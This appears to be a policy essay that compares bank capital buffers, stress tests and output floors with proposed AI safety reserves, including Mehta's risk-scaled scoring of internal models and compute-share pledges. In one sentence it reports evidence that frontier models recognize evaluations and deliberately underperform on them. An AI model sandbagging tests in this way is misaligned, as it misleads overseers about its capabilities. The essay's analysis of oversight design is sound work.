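# Bank capital buffers and stress tests as models for AI safety reserves

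## How bank capital rules work and what they would be asked to do for AI

Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners. It shrinks first when the bank loses money, so regulators require every bank to have a minimum amount of it. Capital buffers are amounts above that minimum that a bank may run down in bad times if it accepts limits on payouts to shareholders and staff. Regulators also run stress tests, in which they project a large bank's losses through a severe hypothetical recession and check how much capital would be left. Much of the present system dates from the years after the 2007–2009 financial crisis, which many banks entered with too little capital to cover their losses.

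Some writers on AI governance propose similar rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One proposal would require developers to spend at least a set percentage of their budget or their compute (the computing capacity used to train, study and run models) on safety research. Another would require them to pledge money against harm in advance, through a bond or insurance. A third would adapt the stress test, with a regulator checking whether a company could still withdraw or repair a misbehaving model when doing so was expensive. The term safety reserve covers whatever a developer must hold, pledge or spend under such rules, whether money, compute, staff time or testing.

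### Capital is a kind of funding

A bank borrows much of its money, largely from depositors, and has to pay it back. The rest comes from its owners, who buy shares and leave past profits in the business. This money from the owners is called capital. The bank owes them no fixed sum, and they get whatever remains after everyone else is paid. Capital therefore equals the value of the bank's assets minus what the bank owes.

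People often mistake capital for cash that a bank must lock away, and the usual phrase, that banks "hold" capital, encourages this. In a speech, *Why Bank Capital Matters*, Barr (2022), then the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, warned that capital is not "money in a vault". *The Parade of the Bankers' New Clothes Continues*, by the economists Admati and Hellwig (2024), collects examples of the error, including a US senator's statement at a 2023 hearing that capital rules keep money "on the sidelines" and a *New York Times* article that described capital as "cash-like assets".

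In their example, a bank has 97 billion dollars of deposits and 3 billion of capital, and keeps 15 billion of its assets in cash. It loses 4 billion on its loans, which leaves it with assets of 96 billion and debts of 97 billion. The bank is now insolvent, and the cash doesn't help because the bank already owed it to depositors. If the same bank had 85 billion of deposits and 15 billion of capital, the same loss would leave the owners with 11 billion, and the depositors would lose nothing.

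A bank needs cash when many depositors want their money on the same day, and separate liquidity rules deal with that danger. Capital, by contrast, covers losses larger than the bank expects. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, gives the example of a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to repay nothing. The bank can recover that loss by charging slightly more than 5% interest on every loan. It needs capital for a year in which fifteen or thirty people fail to repay.

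### A bank with 8 of capital

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, debts of 92 and therefore capital of 8. Regulators compare that capital with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Under the US weights in the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a government bond counts for 0% of its value, most home mortgages for 50% and most loans to companies for 100%. If the bank has 20 in government bonds, 40 in mortgages and 40 in company loans, its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 20 + 40 = 60, and its capital ratio is 8 ÷ 60, or 13.3%.

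Now 4.5 of the company loans go bad.

| | Before the loss | After the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Government bonds (weight 0%) | 20 | 20 |
| Mortgages (weight 50%) | 40 | 40 |
| Company loans (weight 100%) | 40 | 35.5 |
| Total assets | 100 | 95.5 |
| Debts | 92 | 92 |
| Owners' capital | 8 | 3.5 |
| Risk-weighted assets, kept at 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Capital ratio | 13.3% | 5.8% |

The debts have not moved. The owners have taken the whole loss, and the depositors may not even notice. (Strictly, the write-off would also cut risk-weighted assets to 55.5 and put the ratio at 6.3%. The example keeps them at 60 for simplicity, and the consequences under the rules are the same.)

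The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, the international standard that national regulators adapt into their own law, sets the minimum for this kind of capital at 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. At 5.8%, the bank meets that minimum but falls within the standard's conservation buffer, which runs from 4.5% to 7%. It can go on lending as before, but it must keep 60% of its earnings, which leaves at most 40% for dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. A bank that has just lost more than half its capital probably has no earnings that year, in which case it cannot make any net payouts.

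Banks must also meet minimums of 6% and 8%, and they may count certain other instruments toward these, such as long-term debts that rank behind depositors. The bank in the example meets these minimums only if about 2.1 of the 92 consists of such instruments.

### The layers

The minimum applies at all times. Below it a bank faces escalating intervention by its regulator, up to closure.

The conservation buffer works differently because the Basel Committee intends banks to use it. The closer a bank comes to the minimum, the more of its earnings it must keep. It must keep 40% near the top of the buffer's range, then 60%, then 80%, and all of them once its capital ratio falls to 5.125%. The Committee chose mild limits at the top of the range so that banks would not treat 7% as the real minimum. In the United States, a large bank's stress test result sets the size of its buffer, which must be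 at least 2.5%.

A national authority adds a countercyclical buffer of up to 2.5% on top of other capital requirements when it judges that lending is growing dangerously fast. It announces an increase up to a year ahead and can cancel it immediately when trouble arrives. British regulators treat 2% as the neutral setting, while US regulators have never set the buffer above zero, according to the Congressional Research Service.

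The largest banks carry a capital surcharge because their failure would do the most damage to everyone else. The Basel surcharge ranges from 1% to 3.5%, though no bank is currently in the top step, and the US version has reached 4.5%. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reported in December that six US banks face a higher surcharge at home than under Basel. That may not last, because the Federal Reserve is about to finalize a revised surcharge, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

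Finally, the leverage ratio compares capital with total assets, without risk weights. It guards against weights that are wrong or that banks learn to exploit. Before 2008, banks bought mortgage securities that carried low weights and good returns, then lost heavily on them. If the example bank moved all its money into assets with a weight of zero, the risk-weighted rules would require almost no capital, but the US leverage ratio of 4% would still require about 4. After its loss, the bank passes this test narrowly, at about 4.6%, and only because some of its other instruments count.

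The rules set a hard minimum and a buffer above it for bad years, but the buffer has been hard to use in practice. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) describes banks that stay well above their requirements and may cut lending in a downturn to avoid entering the buffer range, where automatic payout limits begin. The Bank's policymakers now want to move towards a single buffer that regulators can release in a crisis and that banks can use without automatic payout limits. This probably matters for the design of AI reserves, since a developer that expects a penalty for drawing on its reserve will try hard to avoid doing so.

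### Why regulators do not leave the choice to banks

Part of the answer is limited liability. Shareholders can lose only what they have put into a company, so their stake is worth assets minus debts, or zero if that figure is negative. Suppose the example bank is offered a gamble with even odds of gaining 10 or losing 14. The gamble loses 2 on average, so nobody risking only their own money should take it. But the bank's owners have only 8 to lose, so they make 1 on average, and creditors or the state bear the other 6 of any loss. After the earlier loss, with capital down to 3.5, the same gamble is worth 3.25 to the owners. It loses them money on average only if they have more than 10 at stake. This is what Barr means by "skin in the game", and it explains why a weak bank is more dangerous than its size suggests.

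Creditors normally restrain a company that takes too much risk by charging it more or refusing to lend. State guarantees weaken that check in banking. Insured depositors get their money back even if the bank fails, and large lenders may expect the government to rescue a big bank, so both lend cheaply to banks that take too much risk. Economists call the resulting temptation to take risks moral hazard. Capital rules make a bank's owners bear the first losses, before the public does.

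Bank failures also harm people who never dealt with the bank, and a bank's owners have no reason to count that harm when they weigh a risky loan. Barr (2026), in *Deregulating in a Financial Boom*, reports that six million US households lost their homes to foreclosure after the 2008 crisis and that employment took six years to recover. He puts the cost of clearing up the American savings and loan failures of the 1980s at $160 billion, about 5% of a year's national output.

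Banks answer that capital is expensive and that higher requirements mean less lending. Admati and Hellwig reject most of this. Shareholders want a higher return than depositors because they carry more risk, but when a bank has more capital, each dollar of it carries less risk, so shareholders require a lower return. Much of the remaining advantage of debt comes from tax breaks and state guarantees, which save the bank money at taxpayers' expense. Barr was more cautious in 2022 and allowed that banks might pass some extra cost on to borrowers. How much capital is enough is also disputed. The Bank of England uses a system-wide benchmark of around 13% of risk-weighted assets, with a somewhat broader measure of capital than the example's. Admati and Hellwig argue that capital of at least 15% of *total* assets would make banks significantly safer. The example bank, which has 8, would need at least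 15. US policy is moving toward lower requirements. Barr, who voted against the changes for large banks, calculated in June 2026 that recent rules and proposals would cut required capital at the eight largest banks by 6%, or $60 billion.

### Which of these reasons apply to an AI developer

Limited liability applies to frontier AI developers just as it does to banks. If a developer's model caused harm worth several times what the company owns, its shareholders would lose only their shares, and the victims would not be compensated for the harm its assets couldn't cover. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The threat of damages restrains it less because it could never pay the full amount.

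The concern about harm to outsiders also applies to AI, and seems the strongest of the three reasons. A bank's failure harms strangers indirectly, through the economy, while a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers more directly harms people who may never have heard of its developer.

The comparison with banks is weak on state guarantees, because AI developers have no insured depositors. A government might well rescue a developer it thought strategically important, and investors who counted on a rescue would behave much like the lenders to a very large bank. But an argument for AI reserves should not rely much on this possibility, because it is a guess about future policy, whereas deposit insurance is law.

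Even where the reasons for bank capital rules also apply to AI, copying the bank rule would achieve little. Admati and Hellwig point out that healthy companies outside banking rarely have less than 25% of their funding in capital, though no law requires it. An AI developer that had raised most of its money by selling shares would already meet a bank-style ratio, so the rule would make it no safer. Its capital would also have funded assets such as chips, data centers and models, some of which could lose their value in the same week that a model had to come offline.

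A second difference affects the cost of almost every AI proposal. A bank that replaces 7 of debt with 7 of capital can still make every loan it made before, but compute used for safety research cannot train the next model in the same hour. A safety reserve of compute would therefore more or less take resources out of use, as many people wrongly believe a bank capital requirement does. Supporters of such a reserve can't borrow the argument from banking that the requirement costs society very little, so they have to show that the reserve's benefits justify the compute it uses.

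### Model correction and what it costs

Bank capital guards against losses on loans. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a loan loss is model correction, which means retraining, restricting, rolling back, withdrawing or shutting down a model that behaves badly. Each of these harms the business differently. Restricting a model drives off the customers who relied on the blocked feature. Rolling back to an older version means selling a worse product. Retraining takes up compute and engineers that the company had planned to use on its next model. Withdrawal stops the revenue altogether while customers try out a rival.

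Correcting models that a company uses only internally is also disruptive. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an early-warning system for these models, with pre-agreed response plans that include cutting a model off from the network and revoking access to it. If the developer's engineers use that model to write code and run experiments, cutting it off slows their work on everything else.

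An invented example shows how the incentive can go wrong. A developer worth $100 billion earns $20 billion a year from one model. Its engineers find a fault and think there is a 1% chance that it will lead to $500 billion of harm. Taking the model offline for six weeks to fix it would cost $2.3 billion in revenue, plus another $2 billion in the first year if a tenth of the customers never came back. The expected harm to society is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, so the fix is worth making even at a cost of $4.3 billion. But the company can't lose more than the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. If it considers only the money, it leaves the model running. More generally, if *p* is the chance of harm, *H* the size of the harm, *W* the worth of the company and *C* the cost of correction, society gains from the correction when *pH* > *C*, but the owners gain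 only when *p* × min(*H*, *W*) > *C*.

Real companies also care about their reputation, their staff and what regulators might do next, so the calculation overstates the problem, perhaps by a lot. But it also leaves out competition, which makes the problem worse. A developer that pauses alone may fall behind in a race it believes it has to win. Banks face a milder form of this problem. The Basel Committee does not allow a bank with depleted buffers to keep paying generous dividends as a show of strength, partly because other banks may do the same, until the whole sector is paying out money when it should be saving. A rule that binds every bank makes it less embarrassing for any one of them to stop. A correction rule that bound every developer could reduce the disadvantage of pausing first, at least among the companies it covered.

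### Four jobs for a reserve

Discussions of AI reserves often use "reserve" and "buffer" loosely, without distinguishing between four jobs a reserve might do. It can absorb a loss, so that the company survives a bad event and keeps meeting its obligations. It can give the owners something to lose, which changes their behavior before anything goes wrong. It can pay to fix the model or compensate the people it harmed. It can also give outsiders evidence that the company could act when it had to.

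Bank capital does the first two at once, because the 8 that absorbs the loss is the owners' own money. It is much worse at repair, because it protects depositors but does nothing directly for a family that loses its home in the recession afterwards. Banks show readiness mostly through the stress test.

The AI proposals divide the jobs differently. A minimum safety share is meant mainly for repair, by having people, methods and compute in place before a model misbehaves. Its supporters also hope the research will help prevent misbehavior, a job with no close counterpart in bank capital. The share doesn't give the owners more to lose if harm occurs, because the company spends the money either way.

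A bond is meant first to give the owners something to lose, and second to pay for repair, including compensation. How well it serves the first purpose depends on where the money comes from. In the invented example, if the developer paid for the bond out of its existing $100 billion, a penalty would be quicker and more certain, but the owners' maximum loss would not increase.

A scenario test is meant to show readiness. It supplies no money or compute, but a regulator could use the result to set the size of the other reserves, much as US regulators do with banks.

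None of the three proposals is chiefly designed to absorb a loss, which is the first thing bank capital does. The equivalent for a developer would be enough spare money, or a good enough fallback model, to get through several weeks without its main product. A scenario test could reveal that a company lacked both, but none of the proposals would directly supply either. Mehta uses "buffer" to mean the extra budget, time and independent audits that a developer would have to devote to a riskier model. These are precautions, and a developer could not draw them down after a loss as a bank draws down its capital. They do follow the principle behind risk-weighted assets, that the requirement should grow with the risk.

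## Safety requirements that rise with a model's risk

Mehta's scheme is probably the most direct attempt to turn that principle into a rule for AI developers. It covers models that a company uses internally for research, testing and production. Mehta starts with these models because companies often use their most capable models in-house before releasing them, and because few laws apply to a model that a company never sells. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot, which legislators could later make compulsory.

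A government coordinator would score each model on how much damage it could do, how thoroughly people have tested it, and how steadily it behaves under pressure. A model with worse scores would face more restrictions and testing.

### The three measures

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) is an estimate of how much damage a model could do if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developer did not intend. The formula is

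ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the amount of computing used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. *A* is the model's autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry so far. *R* is the model's reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect, on a scale from 0 to 1, where the most widely deployed model is 1.

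Because the formula multiplies its factors, a very low value for any one of them lowers the whole score. A powerful model in a sealed environment has almost no reach, so its ECAR is close to zero. Mehta recognizes that this is dangerous because a company can quickly connect a sealed model to other systems. The coordinator would therefore recalculate the score whenever the model's reach changed and apply a small minimum value of *R* to any model above a capability threshold. Mehta proposes no such minimum for *A*, so a frontier model that only answered questions could score near zero even if its answers would help someone build a weapon.

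Cumulative Red-Team Hours measure testing. A red team is a group of people who attack a system to find its flaws. The coordinator takes each team's hours (*h*), multiplies them by a weight for independence (*i*) and a weight for access (*a*), and adds up the results:

Red-team hours = sum of *h* × *i* × *a*

An hour of testing counts for more when the tester has greater access to the model. The access weight is 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internal workings, 0.7 for those who can retrain it, 0.4 for those who can only query it but at a higher rate than ordinary users, and 0.2 for those with ordinary query access. Mehta compares the measure to a haircut in finance, where a lender counts collateral at less than its market price because the price may fall. A model with few weighted hours faces stricter requirements because, although it may be safe, it hasn't been tested enough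 to know.

The Alignment Robustness Score measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistently a model refuses what it should refuse, follows policy and uses tools with restraint. The model is tested on a standing set of hostile prompts and long tasks that it carries out by itself. This is the vaguest of the three measures, because Mehta lists the score's components but gives no formula for combining them. The score also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in real use, and Mehta cites evidence that frontier models can recognize some evaluations and deliberately underperform on them.

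### Model X

To show how the measures fit together, Mehta invents a model that about 400 researchers at one company use as a research agent. Training Model X took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It has many tools, a lasting memory and the ability to carry out long tasks, but it cannot deploy code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Only staff use it. However, it writes to a pipeline that feeds the company's production systems, which puts its reach at 0.15. The point estimate is then

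3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The coordinator does not use that figure. Each factor also has a range, 0.55 to 0.85 for autonomy and 0.10 to 0.25 for reach, and the coordinator takes the upper end of both:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X falls into it on the conservative figure but not on the point estimate. Mehta, who wants to penalize secrecy, blames this on the company's partial disclosure of what tools the model can use, but that doesn't fully explain the result. If full disclosure had settled autonomy at 0.70 while reach stayed at 0.25, the score would have been 5.25 × 10²⁵, still in the strictest tier. To avoid that tier, the company would also have had to narrow the estimate of the model's reach or reduce the reach itself.

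Three groups have tested the model:

| Testers | Raw hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own red team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. Fully independent testers with full access could make up the difference in 412 hours. The national institute would need 1,030 hours with its present access, and the company's own red team would need more than 1,370. The company therefore has a good reason to let outsiders look inside the model. However, hours are a rough measure of testing quality. Mehta suggests discounting hours spent on weaknesses that others have already explored, and someone would also have to decide how much weight to give an hour of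 automated testing by another AI system.

Model X scores 0.62 for robustness against a floor of 0.75. It refuses standard hostile prompts reliably but becomes less consistent during long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. Together, the three results lead to four controls:

- The company must stop the model from writing to outside networks, except for destinations on an approved list.
- The model loses its access to the code pipeline until an independent audit is complete.
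- The company may not give the model more users or more tools.
- Independent evaluators must test the model before the coordinator reconsiders its tier.

The thresholds are illustrative, and the access weights are placeholders. The paper reports no experiment. The Model X example shows how the arithmetic would work, but there is no evidence yet that a model with a robustness score of 0.62 is more dangerous than one with 0.75, or that 1,000 hours is enough. Mehta proposes to set the real values during the pilot, partly by running simulated incidents.

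### Buffers that hold no money

These requirements, which Mehta calls buffers, are operating restrictions and testing duties, so they cannot absorb a loss as a bank's capital does. If Model X damaged the company's systems despite the controls, the network limits might keep the damage from spreading, but they would not pay for repairs or keep the business running during them. The controls are more like the growth limits that supervisors impose on weak banks than like capital.

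Mehta anticipates a broader objection, that ratios, tiers and buffers give AI regulation "the appearance of rigour" without the conditions that make them work in banking, and so create false assurance. Mehta lists several of those missing conditions and replies that the scheme copies the function of each bank rule rather than its form. On this view, the scores are a first attempt at measurement that the pilot could correct or refute.

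The reply works for one function of bank capital rules, discouraging risk. Risk weights make riskier assets more expensive for a bank to own, and ECAR would make riskier models more burdensome to run. A developer could reduce the burden by cutting a model's reach, much as a bank can lower its capital requirement by selling risky loans. But ECAR would not absorb losses, which is capital's other function, so a regulator would need a separate requirement for that.

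### Tightening the rules when progress is fast

Mehta also adapts the countercyclical buffer, which bank regulators raise when lending grows dangerously fast. Regulators are guided by the credit-to-GDP gap, which shows how far the ratio of lending to national output has risen above its long-run trend. They must publicly take the gap into account but make the final decision themselves, an arrangement known as guided discretion.

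The AI equivalent of the credit-to-GDP gap is a Capability Surge Index, which tracks how fast the combined ECAR of frontier models has risen at developers the coordinator considers systemically important. It measures this growth over a few weeks to a few quarters, because AI changes much faster than bank lending. Two quicker signals supplement it: whether any model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold announced in advance, and how steeply scores are rising on standard tests of AI agents. Mehta concedes that the index cannot distinguish a competitive race from a general acceleration or the spread of good ideas. The credit-to-GDP gap likewise cannot distinguish a dangerous boom from healthy growth in finance.

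The index may have another flaw, because ECAR defines autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leading system. If every major developer's models became twice as autonomous in the same year, each model's value of *A* would stay the same, and the index would reflect only the extra compute. Mehta considers the moving scale an advantage because it keeps up with the frontier. A fixed scale seems better for an index meant to detect the whole industry speeding up, although the agent tests would catch some of what the index missed.

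Tightening safety requirements could dampen a race by reducing what a developer gains from speed. Suppose that during a surge every new frontier model needed an extra month of independent testing. A company that rushed to finish first would then have to wait, and it would know that its rivals would too.

The scheme could also make the race worse. A developer that expects stricter rules next quarter has a reason to finish its model this quarter, or to hide its progress. Mehta lists this as a possible failure of the scheme and proposes gradual increases, a role for developers in setting the thresholds, audits, and penalties for misreporting. Basing the requirement on a trailing average makes it harder to avoid by timing a single release, but a company can still speed up development before the average catches up. That is one reason Mehta adds the dangerous-capability thresholds, which tighten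 controls at once, though a sharp threshold also gives companies a reason to keep their models just below it.

The index also creates a free-rider problem. Because it covers the whole industry, a company that speeds up causes tighter rules for everyone and bears only part of the burden. A rich developer with plenty of testers might not mind. Whether the prospect of tighter rules slows companies down or makes them rush probably depends on whether the rules apply to models already in use. If they do, a company gains little by finishing early, but if they cover only new models, announcing them could set off the rush they were meant to prevent.

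The comparison is weakest when the rules relax. Bank regulators release the countercyclical buffer when losses arrive, so that banks can absorb them and keep lending. Mehta's requirements would relax when progress slows, even though the models in use would be as capable as before. After a serious AI incident, the closest equivalent to a banking crisis, a coordinator would presumably want to tighten the rules. Mehta argues for relaxing them partly on political grounds, because companies and governments may tolerate rules for longer if the rules visibly ease in quiet periods. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that less testing would be safe.

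### How banks reported their own risks

Any rule that depends on a risk score gives companies a reason to report a low one. In banking, the first Basel agreement, in 1988, sorted assets into a few groups with fixed risk weights. A bank could replace a safe loan with a riskier one in the same group and earn more interest without needing more capital. The second agreement, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate the risk of each loan if supervisors approved the models. Many banks ended up with more than 100 models and thousands of parameters.

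*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studis what German banks did with this freedom. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 adopted the new approach, and they made about half of the loans. They had to move their loans over in stages, as supervisors approved one model after another. For several years, the same bank therefore used its own estimates to set the capital requirement for some loans but not others. For both kinds, it reported a probability of default, which is the estimated chance that the borrower would fail to meet its debts within a year.

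| Company loans at the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Bank's estimate sets the capital requirement | Bank's estimate does not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range over the years | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks predicted fewer defaults on loans whose capital requirements depended on the banks' estimates than on other loans, but these loans actually defaulted more often. Banks also charged these borrowers higher interest, which suggests that they knew about the risk. If the capital rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, a 76% increase.

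The loans in the two groups might have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of the banks at once. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default in the coming year. The bank whose estimate counted toward its capital requirement gave a figure 22% to 29% lower, enough to cut the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5% for a typical borrower. Estimates also tended to be lower at banks that were short of capital.

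Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. The models understated risk most for loans made after the reform, and banks did not lower an existing borrower's estimated risk when its loan moved to the new system. It was as if the models had gradually become less accurate once banks gained financially from low estimates. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. Supervisors had approved the better models first. Those models were good at identifying which borrowers were more likely to default, but still underestimated the overall level of risk.

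The study covers company loans in one country and does not weigh the understatement against possible benefits such as increased lending. But Plosser and Santos found similar evidence in *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*. Among banks that had jointly made the same loan, those with less capital reported lower risk.

An AI developer would have at least as much room to make optimistic estimates. If the company behind Model X persuaded the coordinator to use the lower end of each range, its ECAR would be 1.65 × 10²⁵, about a quarter of the conservative figure. Mehta calls gaming the scores the scheme's most structurally important failure mode and proposes fixed rules for assigning autonomy and reach, which any trained evaluator would apply in the same way. The company would publish its own score next to the standard one, and outside auditors could check both.

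Publishing two scores would expose gaps like the one Behn and colleagues found between two banks' estimates for the same borrower, but it would be harder to tell which score was right. The German data included more than 66,000 lending relationships in 2008 alone, and enough borrowers defaulted each year to show that the lower estimates were wrong. A coordinator has no comparable record for checking whether a model's reach was really 0.15.

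### A floor under the estimates

Bank regulators responded by limiting how much a bank could gain from its own models. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) introduced an output floor: the risk-weighted assets that a bank calculates with its models cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standard weights. In other words,

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (the bank's own figure) and (0.725 × the standard figure).

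The example bank has capital of 8 and standard risk-weighted assets of 60, which gives a capital ratio of 13.3%. If the bank's own models put risk-weighted assets at 36, the ratio would rise to 22.2%. But the floor is 0.725 × 60 = 43.5, so using the models can raise the reported ratio only to 18.4%.

The Committee also banned internal models for some assets and restricted them for others, partly because banks have too few defaults to reliably model assets that rarely default. The same problem applies to AI, because catastrophic failures of AI models are even rarer.

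Mehta's fixed scoring rules would serve as an output floor for ECAR, but the 72.5% figure would not transfer well. Suppose the standard rules put Model X at 6.4 × 10²⁵ and the company's own estimate was 3.15 × 10²⁵. A floor of 72.5% would raise the company's figure to 4.6 × 10²⁵, just under the boundary of the strictest tier, so the company would avoid that tier because of its optimistic estimate. Preventing this would take a floor of about 79%. Alternatively, the coordinator could replace the tiers with requirements that rise smoothly. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) moves in that direction for the surcharge on the largest US banks. It would set the surcharge in steps of 0.1 percentage points rather than 0.5, so that a small change in a bank's score no longer causes a big jump.

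Governments still disagree about the output floor. By October 2025 it was in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions, according to the Basel Committee. The US proposal of March 2026 leaves it out, but would also stop the largest banks from using their own models of credit risk to set capital. These banks now calculate their requirement with and without those models and must use the stricter result, as Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* explains. Banks would keep some discretion under the new US rules. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) notes that the risk weight for a company loan would drop from 100% to 65% if the bank's internal ratings classed the borrower as investment grade.

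In the European Union, where banks keep their models, the floor matters more. Walker (2025) reported in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* that the full floor would raise risk-weighted assets by 8% on average by 2033. A senior French regulator wants to reform it, arguing that repairs to the models have already dealt with unjustified differences between banks (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). Supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands have resisted the push for relief (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*). An AI coordinator could expect similar pressure over its scoring rules and would have much less data to support its response.

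### The case for a cruder measure

Some economists would rather rely on the leverage ratio, which measures capital against unweighted assets. The Basel Committee sets the minimum at 3%. Under this rule, a bank gains nothing by describing a loan as safer than it is. Behn and colleagues think their evidence supports simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. Miller (2024), in *ChatGPT 4.0 on Simple, Higher Regulatory Capital Requirements*, argues that a simple leverage ratio of 15% would be viable, and complains about the length of the present rules. Miller estimates that rules on bank capital make up at least a fifth of the words in two US bank regulators' codes.

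An unweighted rule discourages safe activities. If the leverage ratio is the requirement that limits a bank, a government bond uses up as much of its capital as a risky loan of the same size that pays far more interest, so the bank has a reason to prefer the loan. US regulators eased their leverage standards for the largest banks partly to stop discouraging low-risk business such as trading in government debt, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025). They kept the leverage ratio as a backstop to the risk-weighted rules, so a bank still has to satisfy both.

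For AI, the nearest equivalent to total assets is probably raw training compute, which amounts to setting both *A* and *R* in Mehta's formula to 1. A large training run requires thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and leaves bills and usage records that an auditor can examine. The measure should count operations actually performed rather than "effective" compute, which usually adjusts for better algorithms. A developer could argue over the size of that adjustment, just as a bank argues over a default probability.

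Training compute alone would be a poor measure of danger. A company can make a model more capable without enlarging the original training run by improving its algorithms, training the model on the outputs of a stronger one, or letting it compute for longer on each task. Two developers could also split a project between them. Counting all the compute a company uses to develop and run a model would close some of these gaps but would require more bookkeeping.

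Another crude measure would be a count of the people and systems with access to a model. It is easier to check than a reach score, but a company could cut access shortly before the count and restore it afterwards. Banks have similarly shrunk certain activities at the end of the year, when regulators measure them. The US proposal would use averages of daily or monthly values instead, and an AI coordinator could do the same with access logs.

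Banking's combination of weighted and unweighted rules seems the better model here. Every model above a raw compute threshold would need a minimum number of independent testing hours and basic network controls, whatever its other scores. ECAR could add to those requirements but never reduce them. The minimums would also cover the frontier model that scores near zero because it only answers questions.

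The minimum would have to be fairly modest. If it were so strict that the scores rarely raised requirements above it, a company would usually face the same requirements whether it isolated a model or connected it to everything, and would have little reason to isolate it.

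## Minimum shares of compute or budget for safety work

A minimum safety share requires a company to devote at least a stated percentage of its total compute or budget to safety research, whatever models it builds, whereas a testing minimum applies to each model separately. Like the leverage ratio, the share doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of how dangerous a model is. But a regulator still has to decide how to define the total and which work counts as safety research, and a company could gain a lot by influencing either decision. Regulators have little experience to learn from. One developer made a public pledge and apparently didn't keep it, and another has published figures for a single week.

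### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to study how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by that date, to use over four years.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips and had never come close to providing the promised 20% of compute.

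According to *Fortune*, the company also never told the researchers how it would calculate the figure. It might have meant a fifth of the 2023 stock in every one of the four years, or a twentieth each year, which adds up to a fifth. Suppose the company had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and doubled its capacity every year:

| Year | Total capacity | Safety share at 20 units a year | Safety share at 5 units a year |
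|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| All four years | 1,500 | 5.3% | 1.3% |

Even on the generous reading, and even if OpenAI had kept its word, the team's share would have fallen to 2.5% once the company's compute had doubled three times. Banks can't shrink their requirement this way, because regulators compare capital with the assets a bank has now, and a bank that doubles its loans needs twice as much capital. A safety share would likewise have to be a percentage of current compute, such as everything the company used in the last quarter.

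### A third of the research budget

The best-known call for a much larger share also came in May 2024. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers asked major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They based the one-third figure on their view that safety funding should be comparable to capability funding, rather than on an estimate of what the work would cost.

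A budget covers staff as well as compute, so safety's share of the budget can differ from its share of compute. A hypothetical developer spends $10 billion a year on research, with $7 billion going to compute and $3 billion to staff. If safety gets 6% of the compute ($0.42 billion) and a fifth of the staff budget ($0.6 billion), it gets about 10% of the total. The company could truthfully report a safety share of 6% or 10%. To raise safety to a third of the total budget by hiring alone, it would have to spend 97% of its staff budget on safety, so in practice it would have to move compute as well.

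A budget share includes safety work that needs more staff than compute. It is also easier to inflate, since a company can assign a generous portion of its executives' salaries or office rent to safety. Compute use leaves machine records, which is probably why the more recent proposals set the minimum in compute.

### What a 6% share is a share of

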